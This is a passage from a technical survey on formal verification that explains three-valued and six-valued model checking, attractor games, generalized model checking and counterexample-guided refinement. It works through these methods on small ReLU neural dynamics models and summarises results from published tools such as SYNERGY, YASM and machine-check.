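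Boundary cells can keep the model checker from finding violations as well as from proving safety. Suppose that under f only states from 2.2 upwards are unsafe. The cell U then contains both safe and unsafe states, and its only edge leads back to itself, so its verdict is unknown. Yet every state in U violates the property within one step, because it steps to 2.5 or above. If the engineer splits U at 2.2, the lower part has a total edge to the upper part, which is entirely unsafe, so the model checker refutes the property for both parts.

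### Six values for finding errors

A refuted verdict in three-valued logic means that every state of a cell violates the property. To report an error, one violating initial state is enough. Ball and colleagues therefore add three values that describe some of the states in a cell. They point out that an abstraction could in principle count how many states satisfy or violate a property, but that this would lose much of what abstraction saves. Their values distinguish only between no known state, at least one, and all:

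| Value | What it guarantees about the states of the cell |
|---|---|
| T | all satisfy the property |
| F | all violate it |
| T∃ | at least one satisfies it |
| F∃ | at least one violates it |
| M | at least one satisfies it and at least one violates it |
| ⊥ | nothing |

M stands for "mixed". "Not" swaps T with F and T∃ with F∃, and leaves M and ⊥ unchanged. If p and q both have the value T∃, "p and q" has the value ⊥, because the state that satisfies p may not be the one that satisfies q. If p has the value M and q has T∃, "p and q" has the value F∃, because the state that violates p also violates "p and q".

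The rules for giving "all next states satisfy φ" the value T or F are those of three-valued logic. The new rule gives a cell C the value F∃ if C has an onto must edge to a cell D whose value is F∃, M or F, which means that at least one state in D violates φ. The edge has to be onto so that the violating state has a predecessor in C wherever it lies in D. If the rules for F and F∃ both apply, the model checker uses F because it is stronger.

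These rules refute g on the finer cells. The total edge to U gives [1.6, 2) the value F. The image of [1.3, 1.6) covers [1.6, 2), so the edge between them is onto and [1.3, 1.6) gets F∃. Onto edges also lead from [0, 0.5) to [0.5, 1), then to [1.2, 1.3) and then to [1.3, 1.6), so the first three cells also get F∃. Each half of A therefore contains a state with an unsafe future, and all states in A are initial, so g is unsafe. In the lower half, one such state is 0.2, which leads to 0.7, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.5. This path follows onto edges and then a total edge, as in Ball's path rule.

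The cell [1, 1.2) still gets ⊥. Its edge to [1.3, 1.6) is total but not onto, because the cell's image stops at 1.5. A total edge propagates only the value F backward, but [1.3, 1.6) has only F∃.

The rule for "all next states" never returns M, even when both kinds of state exist. But for a network, "all next states" and "some next state" mean the same thing, so an engineer can apply both rules and combine the answers. Suppose U is cut at 2.5. The image of B under f is [1, 2.5), which covers B and [2, 2.5). For "the next state is below 2", the edge to [2, 2.5) gives F∃ and the edge from B to itself gives T∃. Together they prove that the property is mixed at B.

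Ball and colleagues state that all six meanings hold for any property in the μ-calculus. This is true for safety violations, because each takes finitely many steps. But the result can fail for infinite runs when cells have infinitely many states. For example, under the repeated assignment x := x − 3, the onto edge from x > 6 to itself gives the value T∃ to "some run stays above 6 forever", although no run does.

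### Refuting with may edges alone

May edges alone can also refute a property. If every may successor of a cell leads to danger, then the cell does too, whichever successor its states step into.

Charlton and Huth (2008), in *Falsifying safety properties through games on over-approximating models*, turn this argument into a game for programs. Two players move a token along the may edges. The falsifier tries to bring it to a place where every state is bad, and the preventer tries to stop this. The falsifier moves where the program makes a free choice, and the preventer moves everywhere else. A position is hopeless in any of three cases:

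- all its states are bad,
- the preventer moves there and every successor is hopeless,
- the falsifier moves there and at least one successor is hopeless.

The model checker applies these rules until they yield no new positions. The resulting set, the attractor, contains every position from which the falsifier can force a win. Charlton and Huth prove that every state in a hopeless position has a run that reaches a bad state.

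The preventer's rule depends on the program not stopping. Each state has a next state, which lies in one of the listed successors, and all of those are hopeless. The falsifier's rule needs the stronger condition that every state in the position can take the chosen edge. This holds for a free choice because either option is always available.

One example is a faulty program that picks a natural number and computes its square root. The abstraction records only whether each variable is negative, zero or positive. The falsifier picks a positive number, and every path from there ends in the error. If the preventer made that choice, it could avoid the error by picking zero, and the model checker would not find the error.

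A neural dynamics model without inputs makes no free choices, so the preventer moves at every cell. A cell is then hopeless if it lies in the unsafe set or if all its may successors are hopeless. For g, this takes five rounds after U, with each round adding the cells whose successors are all hopeless already:

| Cell | Three-valued verdict | Six-valued verdict | Round in which it becomes hopeless |
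|---|---|---|---|
| U | refuted | F | 0 |
| [1.6, 2) | refuted | F | 1 |
| [1.3, 1.6) | unknown | F∃ | 2 |
| [1.2, 1.3) | unknown | F∃ | 3 |
| [1, 1.2) | unknown | ⊥ | 3 |
| [0.5, 1) | unknown | F∃ | 4 |
| [0, 0.5) | unknown | F∃ | 5 |

The round number also limits the number of steps. Every state in [0, 0.5) reaches x ≥ 2 within five steps, and every state in [0.5, 1) does so within four. This result refutes g for all of A without a sample or a certified must edge.

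Spurious edges are harmless here as long as they lead to hopeless cells. An outer bound that includes the right-hand ends of the intervals adds an edge from [0, 0.5) to [1, 1.2) and another from [1.2, 1.3) to [1.6, 2). Each starting cell would seem to have two possible successors, so a verifier using only those bounds could not certify the total edge from either cell. The attractor and the cells' round numbers would still be the same.

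Loops between cells are a more serious obstacle. On the original cells A, B and U, the attractor contains only U. B has an edge to itself, so the preventer can stay there forever, although every real trajectory of g leaves B within three steps. The cuts at 1.2, 1.3 and 1.6 break this loop, and the cut at 0.5 breaks the one at A. The method also requires every state in a cell to violate the property. If even one state in an initial cell is safe, the attractor cannot contain that cell, but an onto edge or a sample could still refute the model.

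#### The same rule in other forms

A cell is refuted if some set-valued must transition from it leads only to refuted cells. Wei and colleagues explain that model checkers can prove more with set-valued transitions than with ordinary ones, but have difficulty storing them in the compact data structures they use for large graphs. For a network, the attractor needs only one set-valued must transition per cell, the full list of the cell's may successors, which the may graph already stores.

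If must edges are also available, Charlton and Huth let the falsifier move at every position that has an outgoing must edge, and they delete the other edges from that position. This deletion is sound because the program is deterministic there, so a step that every state takes is the only step any of them takes. The new graph refutes everything that the must edges alone refute. However, they could construct cases in which it refutes less than the original game, and they do not know how often this happens in practice.

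Gurfinkel and Chechik, in *Why Waste a Perfectly Good Abstraction?* (2006), built a similar rule into YASM, a model checker for C programs. In one of their examples, the program reaches a certain line whichever branch of an if-statement it takes. The model checkers SLAM and BLAST would need another predicate to determine which branch is possible, while YASM can report that the line is reached without it. In another example, the program assigns x a value computed with a square root and a cube, which would be difficult for an automated prover to handle. YASM doesn't need to reason about that value, because the program reaches its last line whichever branches it takes.

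They tested YASM on five programs of 2,240 to 6,885 lines. YASM took 25.1 seconds on one program where BLAST took 152, and 2.5 seconds on another where BLAST took 1. They warn that the two tools work too differently for a direct comparison. Only one of the five programs contained a reachable error, which YASM confirmed in 5.7 seconds, so the test provides little evidence about refutation.

### Generalized model checking

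Some unknown verdicts come from Kleene's tables rather than from the abstraction. If p is unknown at a cell, "p or not p" is also unknown, although every state satisfies it. The table for "or" gives unknown whenever both inputs are unknown, even if one is the negation of the other.

Edges can cause the same problem. Suppose the only edge from cell C is a may edge to cell D, where p and q are both false. Consider the property "p is true at all next states, but q is not" at C. If the edge is real, p is false at D, so the property is false. If the edge is spurious, C has no next states, so q is trivially true at all of them and the property is again false. The three-valued rules nevertheless return unknown.

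Bruns and Godefroid proposed a more thorough definition that considers every complete system obtainable by settling the abstraction's unknown labels and edges. A property is true if it holds in all of these systems, false if it holds in none, and unknown if it holds in some but not others. To compute the verdict, an algorithm checks whether at least one of the systems satisfies the property and whether at least one satisfies its negation. Bruns and Godefroid call the problem solved by each of these checks generalized model checking. It is the same as ordinary model checking when nothing is unknown, and becomes satisfiability, the question of whether any system has the property, when everything is unknown.

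Godefroid gives an example where thorough checking reaches a definite verdict. A program sets x to 1 and y to 0, then changes x to an even number and y to an unknown one. The property requires y to be odd after this change, and x to be odd or y to be even at every point. Since x is even after the change, y would have to be both odd and even. The thorough verdict is therefore false, while the three-valued verdict is unknown.

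The extra precision can take much more computation. The table shows how the worst case depends on the length of the formula:

| Logic | Ordinary or three-valued checking | Satisfiability | Generalized checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | linear | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Propositional logic with AX | linear | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL | linear | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
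| μ-calculus | in NP and coNP | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

LTL describes single trajectories, while CTL can express that some or all trajectories from a state have a property. PSPACE problems can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. EXPTIME-complete problems need exponential time in the worst case, and 2EXPTIME-complete problems need doubly exponential time.

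Formulas are usually short, and running time grows more slowly with the number of cells than with formula length. For CTL, generalized checking takes time at most quadratic in the size of the abstraction. For LTL, it takes linear time for safety properties and quadratic time for properties such as "every request eventually gets a response". Quadratic growth still matters for large grids, since the square of a million is a trillion. Godefroid therefore suggests running the three-valued check first, using the generalized check only if the verdict is unknown, and refining the abstraction if the verdict is still unknown.

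The second step adds nothing for many properties. Godefroid and Huth (2005), in *Model Checking Vs. Generalized Model Checking*, studied when the two checks agree. Suppose the engineer rewrites a formula so that "not" stands only in front of basic conditions. If no basic condition then appears both with and without "not", the two checks always agree. Godefroid adds that they agree for many formulas used in practice. They agree for the safety property "always outside the unsafe set" because it mentions the unsafe set only once.

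Generalized checking therefore leaves both halves of A unknown under g, although the attractor refutes them. The cell [1.3, 1.6) has may edges to [1.6, 2) and U but no total must edge, so one of the systems that fit the abstraction has no next state there. Generalized checking allows this system, and a trajectory that stops in that cell never becomes unsafe. The attractor excludes such systems because a neural network always returns a next state.

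## Refinement: turning unknown into proved or refuted

When a model checker returns "unknown" for a safety property, the graph contains a path of may transitions from an initial cell to an unsafe one, but nobody has shown that a trajectory follows it. Refinement changes the abstraction until no such path remains or a trajectory is shown to follow one. For the safe network f, the graph still contains the path A, B, U.

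### What to do about an undecided edge

An engineer who finds an undecided edge on a path to the unsafe set has three options:

1. search harder for a witness, with more samples, a gradient search or a complete solver
2. tighten the outer bound of the starting cell
3. split the starting cell, so that each part gets its own bound

The engineer doesn't know whether an edge is real or spurious, so it makes sense to alternate between searching, which can succeed only if the edge is real, and tightening the bound, which can remove the edge only if it is spurious. Splitting a cell usually tightens the bounds as well, because fewer neurons switch inside a smaller cell, but the engineer must then compute a bound and edges for each new cell.

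Splitting a cell is the only option when the edge into it and the edge out of it are both real but no trajectory takes both. This is the case for A, B, U under f, where only splitting B can separate the states that arrive from A and the states that leave for U.

Shoham and Grumberg (2004), in *Monotonic Abstraction-Refinement for CTL*, give an algorithm for finding which cell to refine. It starts at an initial cell with an unknown verdict and follows unknown verdicts from cell to cell until it reaches one that introduces uncertainty of its own. They prove that this happens either because a basic condition, such as "unsafe", has no definite label at the cell, or because the cell has an outgoing may edge that is not a must edge. For example, suppose a cell's verdict on "all next states are safe" is unknown because of a may edge to an unsafe cell. The property is refuted at the cell if that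 edge becomes a total must edge, and proved if all may edges to unsafe cells disappear. Either result settles the verdict, so the algorithm splits the cell to try to produce one of them.

### Proving the safe network safe

Cutting B at 1.6 gives the cells [1, 1.6) and [1.6, 2). The image of A is [0.5, 1.5), so A has edges only to itself and to [1, 1.6). We still need to bound the next states of [1, 1.6).

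Interval arithmetic lets relu(x) vary from 1 to 1.6, relu(x − 1) from 0 to 0.6 and relu(x − 1.5) from 0 to 0.1:

lower limit: 0.5 + 1 − 2 · 0.6 + 4 · 0 = 0.3

upper limit: 0.5 + 1.6 − 2 · 0 + 4 · 0.1 = 2.5

The bound [0.3, 2.5] overlaps [1.6, 2) and U, so the two new edges are undecided and the verdict is still unknown. A gradient search finds no witness because from any start it ends either at x = 1, where f is 1.5, or near x = 1.6, where f is 1.3. The failed search suggests tightening the bound.

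As before, the first two neurons and the constant contribute 2.5 − x on this cell. For the lower limit, replacing the third neuron by 0 gives f(x) ≥ 2.5 − x ≥ 0.9. For the upper limit, the straight line that joins the ends of the third neuron's graph is (x − 1)/6, so

f(x) ≤ 2.5 − x + 4(x − 1)/6

This is 1.5 at x = 1 and falls to 1.3 at x = 1.6. The new bound is [0.9, 1.5], so [1, 1.6) has edges only to A and itself. The search from A finds only these two cells and stops. No path from A reaches U, so f is safe.

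The edge from [1, 1.6) back to A is spurious but harmless, because A is also safe. The cell [1.6, 2) still has a real edge to U, but this is harmless too, because no path from A enters the cell.

An engineer could instead have kept interval arithmetic and split the range from 1 to 1.6 into seven equal cells, which would have been enough to bound every next state below 1.59. A tighter bound becomes more valuable as the number of state variables grows, because splitting each of six dimensions into seven intervals makes 117,649 cells.

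The position of the cut also matters. With exact images, any single cut above 1.5 and up to 1.75 proves f safe. Halving B at 1.5, the most obvious choice, is not enough, because f maps 1 to exactly 1.5, which lies in the upper half, and some states in the upper half step into U. Adding a second cut at 1.75 completes the proof.

### Splitting can destroy must edges

If a may edge is excluded for a cell, it stays excluded for every part when the cell is split. But splitting can remove must edges, which can change a verdict from proved or refuted to unknown.

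The exact image of [1, 1.6) under f is [1, 1.5], so the cell has a total must edge to itself. (Replacing the third neuron by a quarter of its input, as in the earlier calculation for B, gives the lower limit 1 and certifies this.) The edge refutes the property "the state eventually reaches 1.6" for the whole cell, since a trajectory that starts there never leaves. Now cut the cell at 1.3:

| Cell | Exact image under f | Total must edge |
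|---|---|---|
| [1, 1.6) | [1, 1.5] | to itself |
| [1, 1.3) | (1.2, 1.5] | none |
| [1.3, 1.6) | [1, 1.3) | to [1, 1.3) |

The image of [1, 1.3) straddles the new boundary, so this cell has no total edge. A model checker that uses only total edges can no longer refute the property, although the network is the same and the cells are finer.

Refinement breaks onto edges in a different way. The image of A covers [1, 1.4), so the edge from A to that cell is onto. If the engineer cuts A at 0.7, the lower part maps to [0.5, 1.2) and the upper part to [1.2, 1.5). Together they still cover [1, 1.4), but neither does so alone, so neither has an onto edge to that cell. Before the cut, the model checker could conclude from a violation in [1, 1.4) that A contains one too, but afterwards it can't tell which half contains it.

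Splitting the target cell can destroy a total edge, but splitting the starting cell can't, because every part inherits the edge. An onto edge can be destroyed by splitting its starting cell, but every part of a split target inherits it. Cutting a cell splits both the start and the target of its edge to itself, so that edge can be destroyed whether it is total or onto.

#### Repairing the loss

Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan proposed early on to keep the old cells in the abstraction alongside the new ones. Under f, the cell [1, 1.3) would then have a total edge to the old cell [1, 1.6). Shoham and Grumberg point out that this preserves old verdicts but does not let the model checker combine them with new ones. The old edge leads to the old cell, but anything learned from the split is recorded only at the halves.

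They use set-valued must transitions instead. After the cut at 1.3, every state in [1, 1.3) still steps into [1, 1.3) or [1.3, 1.6), so the must transition to the set of both cells holds. If neither cell can reach 1.6, the property is refuted again. Their method derives the new set-valued transitions from those that existed before the split, to avoid computing every possible set of targets. Shoham and Grumberg later criticised this shortcut because the inherited transitions may be irrelevant to the property while the ones it needs are missing. In that later work, they test candidate sets during model checking and prove that splitting then never turns a definite verdict into an unknown one.

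For a deterministic network, the repair requires no extra work, since the list of a cell's may successors is already a set-valued must transition. The repair doesn't help with onto edges, which need the reverse, a list of starting cells whose images together cover the target. In the example, the images of [0, 0.7) and [0.7, 1) together cover [1, 1.4). If both are initial cells, a violation in [1, 1.4) still refutes the model, even though we don't know which of the two it comes from.

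A two-valued model checker, which returns only "true" or "false", has a worse problem, because its answer to "some trajectory does this" on a may graph can change with every refinement. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) gives the example of a counter that goes up or down by 1 at each step. In a coarse abstraction, some path of three steps leads to zero, and in a finer one no such path exists. The paper also shows that some systems have properties that further splitting can always switch from true to false or back, as long as the abstraction stays finite. Only properties of all trajectories are certain to remain true once they hold.

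### Tests that decide where to split

The three options at an edge leave open how an algorithm should choose between them. Gulavani, Henzinger and colleagues (2006), in *SYNERGY*, proposed an answer for software, which is to let failed tests determine where to split. SYNERGY keeps two records of a program. One is a partition of the program's states into cells, with an edge wherever some state of one cell can step into another. The other is a collection of states that real test runs have visited, each stored with its predecessor. Each round works as follows:

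1. If a test has visited an error state, report the run as a counterexample. If the graph has no path to the error cell, report a proof.
2. Otherwise, choose a path to the error cell whose first part follows a test run and whose remaining cells no test has visited. The boundary between the two parts is the frontier.
3. Try to construct a test that follows the path across the frontier.
4. If this succeeds, add the new run to the collection, wherever it goes after crossing.
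5. If no such test exists, split the last visited cell into the states that can step across the frontier and those that cannot.

The graph shows which part of the program is still worth testing, and the tests prevent splits where a real run goes through. Both answers, proved and refuted, are sound.

The difference is clear in a small program that takes a number a, counts to 1,000 in a loop that doesn't touch a, and then fails if a is zero or negative. The model checker SLAM works from abstract paths alone. It first finds a possible error path that skips the loop, rules it out by adding the predicate i = 0 for the loop counter i, then finds one with a single iteration, and so on through a thousand predicates. SYNERGY first runs the program with a = 45, and that run completes the loop and stops just before the error. The frontier is now the final check, and a second test, with a = −5, reaches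 the error. Running the loop takes almost no time, while each added predicate requires calls to a theorem prover.

Gulavani and colleagues compared a prototype of SYNERGY with SLAM on 20 small C programs, written to resemble common device-driver code, with a limit of 20 minutes. SYNERGY finished all 20 and SLAM finished 14. SLAM was faster on nine of those 14, by less than half a second on five and by more than six seconds on one. SYNERGY was faster on the other five, including a program with branches inside a loop that took it 2.3 seconds and SLAM 10.3. On four of the six programs that SLAM did not finish, SYNERGY used an extra predicate-guessing step that the tested version of SLAM lacked, and the researchers call this part of the comparison unfair. The prototype handled only single procedures with integer variables.

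The third method in the comparison, an algorithm by Lee and Yannakakis, finished seven programs. It splits reachable cells until each of their edges is either absent or total, which is more than a safety proof needs. In one test program, a loop counts y down to zero, and the error lies behind a condition that is always false. The initial graph already has no path to the error, so SYNERGY stops at once. The Lee–Yannakakis algorithm keeps adding predicates (y > 0, y > 1, y > 2 and so on) to make the loop's edges total, and never stops. Gulavani and colleagues prove that SYNERGY terminates whenever this algorithm does.

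Among SYNERGY's successors, DASH added support for pointers and procedure calls, and SMASH added reusable summaries, which made it faster on the Windows drivers.

#### Why exact splits can go on forever

SYNERGY can also run forever. In an example from the SYNERGY paper, x and y start at 0 and a loop adds x to y for as long as y is not negative. The loop never ends, so the error after it is unreachable. SYNERGY splits on y < 0, then y + x < 0, then y + 2x < 0, and so on, without ever deriving the simple invariant that x and y both stay at or above zero.

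The same happens with the network f. A simulation from 0.8 visits A and B, which makes the edge from B to U the frontier. No trajectory from A crosses it, so SYNERGY's rule splits B where the steps into U begin, at 11/6, or about 1.833. But some states below 1.833 step into the new cell [1.833, 2), so a path to U remains. The next cuts are at 1.778, 1.759 and 1.753, each a third as far from 1.75 as the one before. The cuts approach 1.75, where f maps the state to itself, but never reach it. Since only a cut at or below 1.75 proves f safe, the procedure never ends.

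Each of these splits removes exactly one spurious path and leaves a slightly longer one. The cut at 1.6 works because it removes more than the current counterexample requires. Gulavani and colleagues' algorithm includes an optional step that generalises in this way, and their tool needed it on the last four of its 20 programs. For a network, a tool could place the cut some distance inside the region that looks safe, or round it to a simple number, and then check the result with an outer bound, since a poor guess only adds an unhelpful cell.

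### Closing the gaps in a broken trajectory

SYNERGY starts every test at the beginning of the program. In *Multiple Shooting, CEGAR-based Falsification for Hybrid Systems*, Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2014) instead start short simulations throughout the state space and then join them. They study hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, and assume that the engineer can simulate a system from any state but has no usable equations for it.

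The method begins with a grid of cells but never builds the full graph. It simulates short segments from random states in the cells and records which cell each segment ends in. A path of cells then corresponds to a broken trajectory, a series of simulated segments with a gap between the end of each one and the start of the next. If every state in a cell lies within ε of the cell's representative point, no gap is larger than 2ε, and the gaps on a path of N segments add up to at most 2Nε. The method uses a standard shortest-path algorithm to look for the path from the initial cells to the unsafe cells with the smallest total gap. It then divides the cells along the most promising paths and repeats the simulation and search. In every round it also runs full simulations from the starting states of these paths, and stops as soon as one reaches the unsafe set.

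The two witnesses from the earlier example form such a broken trajectory. Under f, 0.8 steps to 1.3 and 1.9 steps to 2.2, which leaves a gap of 0.6 between 1.3 and 1.9. Under the unsafe network g, smaller cells can close the gap, because 0.95 steps to 1.45 and 1.45 steps to 2.05. Under f, the gaps on any broken trajectory from A to U add up to at least 0.25, since trajectories from A never exceed 1.5 and only states above 1.75 reach U. The total stops shrinking, which suggests that f is safe but doesn't prove it, because the method explores only the cells that its random simulations visit.

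Violations can be hard to find by random simulation. Zutshi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of the van der Pol oscillator, a standard benchmark, from random initial states and found only one violation. An alternative is to search for a broken trajectory, in which one segment starts in the initial set and a second starts near where the first ended. If the second segment reaches the unsafe set, only the gap between the two remains to be closed. In a comparison that included S-TaLiRo, which optimises complete simulations, and dReach, which uses a solver, they report that their tool found violations in many cases where other approaches failed. The tool finds only robust violations, those where all nearby states also lead to the unsafe set.

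In *A Trajectory Splicing Approach to Concretizing Counterexamples for Hybrid Systems*, Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe an earlier version that starts from a given sequence of disconnected segments and closes the gaps with a gradient-based optimiser. They moved away from this version because it requires the system's equations and can get stuck where no small change reduces the gaps. The first objection doesn't apply to a neural dynamics model, whose gradients are easy to compute, so the earlier version may suit networks better than the systems it was designed for.

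### Splitting inputs instead of states

Must edges cause trouble because the cells are chosen before the edges are computed. Onderka and Ratschan (2024), in *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, reverse the order. They start from the initial state, compute a set that contains all its possible next states, use that set as the next cell, and continue until the cells repeat. Each cell contains all the next states of the previous one under the chosen inputs, so every edge is both a may edge and a total must edge, and the abstraction needs only an ordinary graph with some unknown labels. The cells may overlap.

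This is enough to decide both small networks. Under f, the set A = [0, 1) leads to [0.5, 1.5), which leads to [1, 1.5], which leads back to itself. None of these sets intersects the unsafe set U, so f is safe, and the proof needs no split. Under g, the sets after A are [0.5, 1.5), [1, 2.2), [1.3, 4.3), [1.6, 10.6) and [2.5, 29.5). The last lies in U, so every trajectory from A reaches U within five steps. Linear bounds compute the sets for f exactly. In a larger network, looseness in the bounds can accumulate from step to step until the sets cover everything, and then a split is needed.

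Onderka and Ratschan split the inputs. Their systems are digital controllers, in which every bit of a state or input is 0, 1 or X (either). At first all input bits are X. If the verdict is unknown, the algorithm picks a state and an input bit and follows the cases 0 and 1 separately from there. It can also replace bits of a newly computed state by X until a later refinement needs them. Inputs could be split in the same way in a model with a control input, such as a steering command. In a model without inputs, such as f, only the starting state can be split.

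Their main example is the controller of an aircraft's landing gear. It loses power with the gear retracted, restarts, and after two steps enters a state from which it can never extend the gear again. The property to check is "from every reachable state, it is possible to reach one with the gear extended". It combines "every" with "possible", so methods that rely on may edges alone cannot check it. Splitting one input was enough to determine whether the property holds, whereas splitting states took several refinements. The example comes from a real bug they found in a machine-code program with their tool, machine-check.

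They prove that every definite verdict is correct, that refinement never loses a definite verdict, and that the loop always ends for finite systems. To preserve verdicts, a refinement that makes the treatment of one cell more precise must make the treatment of every cell contained in it at least as precise. Otherwise, a smaller cell could end up with vaguer successors than a larger one.

Onderka and Ratschan tested a synthetic system that stores the largest input so far, a copy of an irrelevant input, and an irrelevant counter, and they varied the size of each. Without abstraction, the running time grew exponentially with each size. Splitting inputs on demand removed the growth caused by the irrelevant input, and discarding detail also removed the growth caused by the counter. Neither helped with the largest input, which the property depends on. As its size varied, refinement was slower than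 no abstraction, partly because of the extra bookkeeping that keeps verdicts from being lost. Onderka and Ratschan do not compare machine-check with other tools, since the choice of abstraction would dominate the results.

### What exists for neural networks

No published tool appears to run the whole refinement loop on a neural dynamics model, with outer bounds for may edges, certified must edges, tests that guide the splits, and three verdicts. Several tools implement parts of it.

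The closest work is the predicate abstraction of Vinzent and colleagues, which refines its cells automatically and returns both proofs and confirmed violations. But the networks it analyzes are policies rather than dynamics models, and it does not use must edges to reach verdicts about whole cells. Yang and colleagues abstracted a learned dynamics model but did not refine their cells after an inconclusive check. FABRIC has no graph of cells to refine, and RampoNN does not use failed searches to refine a partition.

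SYNERGY's loop does not require the system to be a program. Simulating a network takes very little computation, and linear bounds can approximate the preimages that the splits require. The main difference is in step 5. A theorem prover can often show that no test of a program crosses the frontier, but for a network, a failed search usually leaves that question open. A tool would therefore need a rule for when to stop searching and either compute a tighter bound or run a complete solver.

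### When refinement must end

If a system has finitely many states, refinement must end, because in the worst case every cell contains a single state. Shoham and Grumberg give this guarantee, as do Onderka and Ratschan. The guarantee applies in principle to any network that runs on a computer, but six 32-bit state variables have 2¹⁹² possible combinations, about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

Refinement is not guaranteed to terminate in general when there are infinitely many states. As Gulavani and colleagues note, checking safety properties of programs is undecidable, so every sound method must run forever on some inputs. ReLU networks that take their own output as input can simulate arbitrary programs if the arithmetic is exact, so the same limit applies to them.

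In *Successive Abstractions of Hybrid Automata for Monotonic CTL Model Checking*, Gentilini, Schneider and Mishra construct a sequence of abstractions in which the n-th is accurate for behaviour with up to n sudden switches. For a broad class of systems, every abstraction is finite, and the set of properties with unknown verdicts never grows as the sequence continues. But safety is undecidable for some of these systems, so for some of them a verdict stays unknown however far the sequence goes.

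A guarantee does exist for systems that are safe or unsafe by some margin. Suppose a network stays safe even if an error of up to δ is added to the state at every step. Let d be the size of the largest cell, L the steepest slope of the network, and e the most by which any outer bound extends beyond the exact image. Choose one state from each cell along a path of may edges. The network's step from one chosen state misses the next chosen state by at most

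L·d + e + d

The first term allows for the edge being taken from a state other than the chosen one, the second for the loose bound, and the third for landing elsewhere in the next cell. If the sum is at most δ, any path to the unsafe set would be a trajectory that reaches an unsafe state with errors of at most δ. The margin rules out such a trajectory, so there is no path to the unsafe set and the model checker returns "proved".

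Unsafe systems with a margin are easier to decide. If small changes to a violating trajectory leave it violating, then a region of initial states leads to the unsafe set, and dense enough sampling finds one of them. An engineer who alternately refines the cells and samples more densely will therefore get an answer whenever the system is safe or unsafe by a margin. Ratschan calls such problems quasi-decidable, because an algorithm solves all the robust cases and may run forever only on the rest.

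The network f tolerates errors of up to 1/6 at every step. Its steepest slope is 3, so with exact images, cells of width d are small enough if 4d ≤ 1/6, and 48 equal cells between 0 and 2 are guaranteed to prove f safe. A single cut at 1.6 also proved it safe. This guarantee also depends on all relevant cells becoming small. SYNERGY's exact splits never end on f, despite its tolerance for error, because the cell that starts at 1 stays wider than 0.75.

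A system without a margin may still be provably safe. If every state above 1.5 were unsafe, f would remain safe, since trajectories from A reach 1.5 but never exceed it. The cell [1, 1.5] and an exact bound would be enough to prove this, but if the bounds were even slightly loose, no amount of splitting would prove it.

### How the number of cells grows

Dividing each of six variables into 48 equal intervals, which the margin argument guarantees is fine enough for f, would produce 48⁶ cells, about 12 billion. Uneven splitting can require far fewer cells, as it did with the cut at 1.6, but it can only reduce the number so far.

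Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, prove a lower bound on the number of cells an abstraction needs to achieve a given error over a fixed number of steps. The bound grows exponentially with the number of state variables and holds for every way of dividing the state space. The proof treats the abstraction as lossy compression, in which the cell containing the starting state is the compressed message and the set of all paths from that cell is the reconstruction. The error is the squared distance between the real trajectory and the most distant trajectory that the paths allow, averaged over time and starting states. With n variables, halving the typical distance multiplies the bound by 2ⁿ, which is 64 for six variables and 1,024 for ten.

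The number of cells needed also grows with how strongly the system spreads nearby trajectories apart. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer tested their bound on the doubling map, a standard chaotic system that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the fractional part. For a given number of cells, the smallest error any abstraction can achieve was only about twice their lower bound. Systems that settle towards a resting point are much easier to abstract. Nested shells around that point make a good abstraction over long runs, because every trajectory moves inwards from shell to shell and ends up in the innermost one.

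The limit concerns average accuracy over the whole state space. A safety proof may need far less, because the abstraction only has to be accurate where trajectories from the initial set come close to states that lead to danger. For f, that is between 1.5 and 1.75. For a trained network with many variables, the accuracy needed depends on the property and can't be known in advance. In the racing game that Vinzent and colleagues tested, only an abstraction with one state per cell was enough.

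## How much remains unknown

An engineer often runs out of time or memory before refinement has made every verdict definite. Some edges may still be undecided, and the natural measure of these is their number per cell. Some states may have no verdict, which is measured by the share of the state space they occupy. In a model with random disturbances, the engineer may also know the probability of staying safe only roughly, and the measure is the gap between the lowest and highest values that the abstraction allows. These measures need not change together, since removing a thousand edges can settle the verdict for a large part of the state space or for almost none of it.

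### Undecided edges

Peper and colleagues counted edges for three systems: a linear system that spirals towards a resting point, a car that a trained network drives up a hill, and the unicycle. They divided the first two into 10,000 cells each and the unicycle into 216,000 (60 intervals per dimension). They built the edges from bounding boxes, from polytopes and from random samples. They also used a much denser grid to estimate which cells are truly safe, and measured how many of those cells each abstraction could verify.

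| System | Successors per cell: boxes | Polytopes | Samples | Safe cells verified: boxes | Polytopes | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 4.07 | 3.64 | 3.27 | 93.1% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| Car | 4.64 | 4.37 | 3.77 | 83.6% | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| Unicycle | 9.62 | 8.72 | 6.68 | 21.7% | 22.0% | 27.1% |

The sampled edges are all real, and the boxes leave out no real edge, so the true number of successors per cell for the unicycle lies between 6.68 and 9.62. The difference is 2.94 undecided edges per cell, or about 635,000 in total, which is 31% of the edges the boxes allow. The counts don't determine how many of these are spurious. Polytopes exclude about 194,000 of the undecided edges, leaving 2.04 per cell.

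The same comparison gives an upper limit on what tighter bounds could prove. Removing an edge never makes a property of all paths harder to prove, so an abstraction with exact edges would verify between 22.0% and 27.1% of the unicycle's safe cells. Proving the rest, at least 72.9%, would take finer cells or an additional argument about the paths.

Peper and colleagues tried one such argument on edges from a cell to itself. These loops matter because the unicycle has to reach a goal, and a path that stays in one cell forever never does. They deleted a loop if repeated bounding boxes proved that every trajectory leaves the cell within a fixed number of steps. This is sound here because the requirement concerns only the order in which the unicycle visits places, not how long it stays in each. With polytopes, deleting roughly 1,100 loops out of 1.9 million edges raised the share of safe cells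 verified from 19.5% to 40.1%. With boxes, deleting about twice as many loops raised it only from 19.2% to 19.6%. The starting figures in these runs are slightly lower than those in the table.

### Edges that no sample has found

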